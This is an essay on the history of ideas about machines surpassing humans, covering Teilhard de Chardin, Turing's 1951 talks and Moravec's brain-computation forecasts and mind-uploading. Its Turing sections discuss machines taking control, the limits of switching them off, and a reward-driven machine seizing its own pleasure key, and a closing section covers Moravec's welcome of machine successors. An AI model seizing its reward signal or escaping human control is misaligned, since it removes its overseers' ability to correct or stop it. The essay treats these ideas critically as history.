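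Teilhard de Chardin thought the shape of the planet forced people together. In *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human*, he compared humanity in 1950 to a substance being compressed in "a closed vessel". Population grows while the Earth's surface stays the same size, and transport and communication extend each person's reach until everyone affects everyone else. Under this pressure people have to organise themselves, and by his law better organisation means more consciousness. He even welcomed unemployment caused by machines, because it freed people to do research.

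The pressure is real, but it need not produce unity. Malthus had started from a growing population and limited land, and predicted hunger. Easier contact between neighbours also makes it easier for them to fight. Teilhard was writing soon after the Second World War, when two great blocs faced each other, and he thought it inevitable that they would "eventually coalesce". Gas molecules have no conflicting interests, so his analogy with a compressed gas gives no reason to expect the blocs to unite.

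In the 1947 paper, Teilhard already discusses computers, describing electronic machines that handle hundreds of thousands of signals a second. He says they spare people tedious work and, by speeding up thought, prepare the way for a revolution in research. He treats them as parts of humanity's common brain, along with radio and television. He doesn't suggest that a computer might think for itself or compete with its makers.

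Teilhard de Chardin came closer to Good about a year later in a follow-up, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*. He writes that consciousness, itself a product of complexity, can now create more complexity on purpose, which produces more consciousness, "and so on". He compares this to a chain reaction and says that evolution is entering an "explosive" phase. The loop has the same form as Good's, but in Teilhard's version humanity improves itself, through social organisation and eventually through control of its own heredity, while in Good's version machines continue the process without human help once it has started.

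### The Omega Point

Teilhard believed that convergence must end somewhere. "Every cone has an apex", he wrote in 1947, and he called the apex of history the Omega Point, where consciousness would be most complex and most unified. With this comparison he assumed what he had to prove, because lines meet at a point only if they keep converging. People could grow more connected for a while and then stop, or draw closer forever without becoming one mind.

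In the follow-up, Teilhard de Chardin declined the "perilous and fruitless task" of forecasting the stages of unification, its probable duration or the form of its end. Elsewhere he gave rough estimates. In 1947 he wrote that completion might take several million years, and in 1950 that humanity had hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, probably millions, though acceleration might shorten this considerably. He said that if he had to bet, he would expect the end to be an explosion of thought rather than a slow decline.

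Teilhard also thought that this final consciousness would escape the death of the planet and pass beyond space and time. He argued that people who can foresee the future will stop working for it if they believe that everything will eventually perish, so some permanent survival must be possible in a universe where evolution continues through human effort. The premise is doubtful, because people who expect the Earth to die billions of years from now still plant trees and raise children. Even if it were true, it would show only that humanity needs to hope for permanent survival, not that the hope is justified.

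Julian Huxley and Peter Medawar, British biologists, disagreed about Teilhard's main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*. Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the 1959 English translation. He agreed with Teilhard that evolution had become conscious of itself in humanity and now continued through ideas and culture, but he could not follow him in reconciling this view with the supernatural side of Christianity. Medawar, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, reviewed the book in the journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He accused Teilhard of using words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics.

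Medawar's complaint applies to the essays too. Teilhard de Chardin writes of a rising "psychic temperature" but gives no way to measure it, so nobody could check whether it had risen. Huxley defends a part of the theory that doesn't need such terms. People pass on what they learn, and research teams solve problems that no member could solve alone, but neither fact implies a single mind or a final point.

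### Steinhart's two firsts

In 2008, the philosopher Eric Steinhart called Teilhard "almost surely the first" to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. On the web page *Philosophy and the Singularity*, dated 14 December 2013, Steinhart called Adams "probably the first writer" to describe a technological singularity and credited him with what is almost certainly the first picture of history as a curve approaching a vertical line.

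The second claim is easier to defend. Adams wrote decades before Teilhard's essays, tied his acceleration to technology and gave a date for the break. He says his curve runs upwards "to infinity", although the numbers behind it stay finite. His account doesn't include thinking machines, but Ulam's sentence doesn't mention them either.

The claim for Teilhard rests on the addition of superintelligence, and partly on Steinhart's rewriting. Steinhart openly replaces Teilhard's concept of consciousness with computation because he considers the older notion obsolete, and this makes the noosphere look much more like a planetary computer than it does in Teilhard's essays. He also acknowledges that Teilhard's singularity comes after the period of rapid technological change, when intelligence has reached the limits of matter. Teilhard identified it with the return of Christ.

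## Turing in 1951 and Moravec in 1988 on computers overtaking people

Teilhard treated electronic computers as parts of a common human brain. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who had designed one of the first, thought they might come to think for themselves and then take control.

Turing said in two BBC radio talks in 1951 that computers could overtake people. He gave "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (c. 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a Manchester programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The talk did not appear in print until 1959, when his mother included it in her biography of him. The BBC broadcast the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May.

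### A machine with a schoolmaster

In the *Heretical Theory* talk, Turing disputes the common saying that you cannot make a machine think for you. He imagines a machine that communicates by typewriter and, having no hands or feet, spends most of its time on games such as chess and Go. He gives it four things:

- a memory, which lists in order everything it has said or heard and every move it has made
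- "indexes of experiences", such as an alphabetical list of words with the times they came up, so that the machine can find earlier situations like the present one
- two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, with which a schoolmaster marks outcomes as good or bad
- a tape of random 0s and 1s, which influences its choices so that experience alone does not settle what it does

When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of its situation in the indexes to find what it did before and how that turned out. If the indications conflict, it might at first just follow the majority. Later it would learn to associate other things with pleasure and pain, until signs of the schoolmaster's anger were enough and he no longer needed to "apply the cane". The schoolmaster must not know how the machine works inside, and the mechanic who built it may not teach it. Turing wanted this rule to prove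 that the mechanic was not cheating, and would have dropped it for early experiments.

Turing suggests that the machine, at a late stage of its education, might investigate how it weighs conflicting indications and adopt a better rule. This self-improvement is limited because the machine changes how it chooses but does not design a better machine, and Turing does not suggest that each improvement would make the next one easier.

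### From cleverness to control

Turing then assumes, for the sake of argument, that people can build such machines. He says that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that at some stage we should expect them "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes Turing's mother, who remembered his fondness for the novel in his late teens and thought it might have set him thinking about intelligent machines.

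The points about death and conversation help explain why machines might get ahead. Turing estimated in 1948 that educating a person takes twenty years or more, and every generation has to start again, whereas a machine could keep what it had learned. Conversation is less certain to help, because two machines may confirm each other's mistakes. It works best when something outside the conversation, such as the result of a game, shows which is right. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned Go purely by playing against itself, and had then won all 100 games against the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

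Turing gives no argument for the step from greater intelligence to control. Intelligence may not be enough, since physicists rarely run governments, and Turing's machine has no hands and a pain key that somebody else controls. He came closest to giving an argument in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He said the people who worked with his planned computer would be its "masters", who wrote its instructions, and its "servants", who fed it cards, and that the computer would in time take over both jobs. If people hand over planning as well as drudgery because the machine does it better, the machine ends up controlling a good deal without taking control by force. This is close to Butler's account, in which each step brings enough benefit to justify it. But people can take back a job they have handed over, as long as they still know how to do it.

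The pleasure key suggests another route, which Turing did not mention. Once it is clever enough, a machine that chooses whatever has led to pleasure has a reason to take control of the key itself.

### The broadcast of 15 May

Turing gave the third of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's most demanding network. A broadcast on the network usually drew around 90,000 listeners, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". He quoted the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had said that such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

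Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he denied that they must know the consequences of their orders. If a program did something interesting that nobody had expected, he would give the machine the credit. His forecast depends on this, because a machine that could produce only what its programmers already knew would never overtake them.

Turing argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any rival calculating machine. He concluded that if a brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He admitted that this assumes the brain's behaviour can in principle be calculated, and that the computer would need enough memory and speed.

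Turing then asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Perhaps they could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He said that pigs or rats might also surpass us one day, but that we expect this to take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would "almost certainly be within the next millennium".

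Here Turing suggests that the switch might work, but in the *Heretical Theory* talk he expects the machines to win, and he does not reconcile the two views. A switch protects people only while they can manage without the machine, and Butler had already described how they might lose that ability.

Turing was bolder about conversation, and thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to tell from a man. But in a BBC discussion in January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The outcome so far falls between his two estimates. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges in five-minute conversations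 picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

### Whom Turing was teasing

Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the visions of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot saw "gentle mockery" of people who feared machines, though with a serious side. Others found Turing alarming. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester in Turing's time, complained of the "Frankenstein nature" of a mechanical mind. The biographer Andrew Hodges, who admired much about Turing, also saw in him "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

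Gonçalves argues that Turing was writing satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who thought their own work was safe from machines. In the 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that the masters would protect their jobs by surrounding them with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report, he wrote that intellectual people were unwilling to admit a rival because they had more to lose. In the *Heretical Theory* talk, he said that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but that they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

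Turing kept up the joke for four years, so it was probably not a throwaway. Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped machines would spread power more evenly, because individuals would educate them, rather than companies or states, but the evidence for this is thinner. It includes a remark that Turing's colleague Max Newman remembered, about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. Machines that take control also do not share it among people. A joke about professors does not explain the May broadcast, in which Turing says that the whole species would feel humbled. He could easily have mocked intellectuals and also expected machines to overtake everyone. Turing kept returning to his forecast, whereas Butler disowned his within months of publishing *Erewhon*.

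### What Good took from Turing

Good joined Turing's codebreaking section at Bletchley Park in 1941, and the two discussed how a machine might play chess. Turing's influence on him is clearest in statistics, where Good developed Turing's method of scoring how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis, and credited him with it.

It is harder to show that Good got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Turing. Good may well have heard Turing say that machines would soon overtake people. But he published his own first version in 1951, eight years before the *Heretical Theory* talk appeared in print. Neither of Turing's 1951 talks contains the central step in Good's argument, that superhuman machines would design even better ones.

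### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Turing had said that a computer could behave like a brain only if it was fast enough. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out how fast it would have to be and when computers would reach that speed. His *Mind Children* (1988) came after Ulam's memoir, Good's paper and Vinge's first article, but it influenced Vinge's 1993 essay, which cites it for the steady improvement of computer hardware.

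Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best understood major part of the human nervous system. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, gives the calculation:

- The retina sends the brain about a million separate signals, each carrying about ten results a second.
- A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result, such as detecting a line or a movement.
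- The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. This was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.
- The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec then plotted the price of computing since 1900 and found that it fell about a thousandfold every twenty years. A typical desk computer was a million times too slow, so closing the gap would take two such periods, or forty years. In the book he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

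The compromise figure of 10,000 looks arbitrary, but if the price falls a thousandfold in twenty years, it falls tenfold in under seven, so a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years. In his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec raised the estimate to 100 trillion. He still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030, because prices had begun to fall faster.

A commentary on the website Serendip Studio objects that Moravec counted what a serial computer needs for only one of the retina's many tasks, while the brain works in parallel. This is a fair reason to think his figure is too low, but the commentary's own, far higher figure assumes that neurons can send a million signals a second, when the actual limit is below a thousand. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing power at between 1 trillion and 100 trillion operations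 a second. His estimate agrees with Moravec's, but he also scaled up from the retina, so an error in that method would affect both estimates.

### Computing power and intelligence

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and Moravec's adviser, had made a more basic objection to an earlier paper by Moravec. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He believed a good enough program might achieve it on the computers of the day, but conceded that the shortest path might well include the extra power.

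Moravec did not think speed was enough. He expected researchers to add abilities to robots a few at a time, much as evolution had done for animals. His robots would learn from signals of success and trouble, which their owners could trigger by saying "good" or "bad", and from a catalogue of the circumstances preceding each signal. This design closely resembles Turing's keys and indexes. In a chapter of his 1998 book, Moravec pointed out that one robot's learning can be copied into others, an advantage Turing had left out of his argument for machines overtaking people.

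His hardware dates turned out to be cautious, and his robot dates much too early.

| Moravec's forecast | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | A Virginia university did it for about $6 million by 2004 |
| The same for $1,000 | 2030 | Sony's $499 PlayStation 5 did it in 2020 |
| Affordable general-purpose robots, first in factories | 2000 | None on the market by then |
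| Robots with a general simulator of the world | Perhaps 2020 | None on the market by then |
| Robots with intellectual abilities like those of humans | 2030 | Not yet due |

The Virginia machine is Moravec's own example, from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He also recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years, but nobody paid for one. The forecast in *Mind Children* did better because it relied on a price trend that ordinary buyers were already sustaining. The chips in a games console do simpler operations than a general-purpose processor, but they are good at the kind of image processing in Moravec's estimate.

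McCarthy was right that computing power alone would not be enough, since neither the Virginia supercomputer nor the PlayStation could think. But he was probably wrong about the computers of 1976. The AI systems that came closest to human abilities needed both new methods and far more computation than Moravec had allowed for. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. At Moravec's figure of 10 trillion operations a second, a brain would take about 60,000 years to do as many. The comparison is rough, because a baby's brain starts with what evolution has built into it, but it suggests that running a mind may take much less computation than producing one.

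By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they were still uneven at ordinary professional work. Robots were further behind. Driverless taxis carried passengers in several American cities, but Moravec had expected household machines that could cook gourmet meals, clean bathrooms and weed lawns, and an industry perhaps larger than car-making. He had explained why this would be hard in *The Universal Robot*, where he wrote that abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that people are not very good at it, while perception is a far older skill that we overlook because everyone has it. He still thought robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, but reasoning and language advanced first, in machines without bodies.

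### Moving a mind into a computer

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec called it an "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area. His solution was for people to become machines.

Moravec imagines a patient who is awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to switch from that tissue to the program and compare the two. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies and the simulation wakes in a new one. It can then run a thousand times faster and copy itself. Nobody has done anything like this, though The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley host telling AI researchers at dinner that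 they could upload their minds instead of having children.

Pressing the button cannot show the patient whether any experience has been lost, which is what they most need to know. The surgeon has adjusted the program until it sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the original tissue, so the patient will report no difference either way. The philosopher John Searle described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain and consciousness shrinks while behaviour stays the same. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this would leave a rational person completely wrong about their own experience, which he found implausible. His reply supports the idea that the simulation would be conscious, but not that it would be the same person.

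Copying makes that harder to believe. If two computers run the program, each has an equal claim to be the patient, but two people cannot both be the same person. Bernard Williams had raised this problem in the 1950s with an imaginary case of two men with Guy Fawkes's memories. Moravec answers in *Mind Children* that a person is a pattern and a process, and "the rest is mere jelly". This explains why replacing the brain's material need not matter, but a pattern can exist in two places at once and a person apparently cannot. One could reply, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that survival in the ordinary sense is not what matters, but Moravec had promised that "you and I, personally" could take part.

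By Moravec's own account, people would not take part for long. He expects them to merge memories and replace their own skills with better ones, until they remember mostly other people's experiences and identity loses its present meaning.

### Welcoming the successors

In the book, Moravec describes a "postbiological" future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insists that this is not oblivion. He expects machines to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and human culture to continue through them. He thinks it will matter little in the long run whether people are part of that culture. In *After Life*, he imagines the resulting civilisation spreading out from the sun and perhaps turning the whole universe into one thinking entity. This resembles Teilhard's Omega Point, except that Moravec's civilisation reaches that state by expanding.

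Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of visions like Moravec's to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which a glorious new world replaces a corrupt one and people escape their mortal bodies. The strong resemblance may explain some of the appeal of these visions, but it does not show that Moravec's forecast is wrong, because his dates depend on the price of computers.

Moravec's welcome for these machines depends more on his calling them our "children". Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them because they expect the children to have lives worth living, and usually to care about some of the same things. Moravec thought that a robot's internal model of the world was the beginning of awareness, and that this would grow into consciousness like ours. If he was wrong, our successors would be the unconscious machines George Eliot imagined in 1879. Even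 if they were conscious, they might inherit human knowledge without caring about anything people value.
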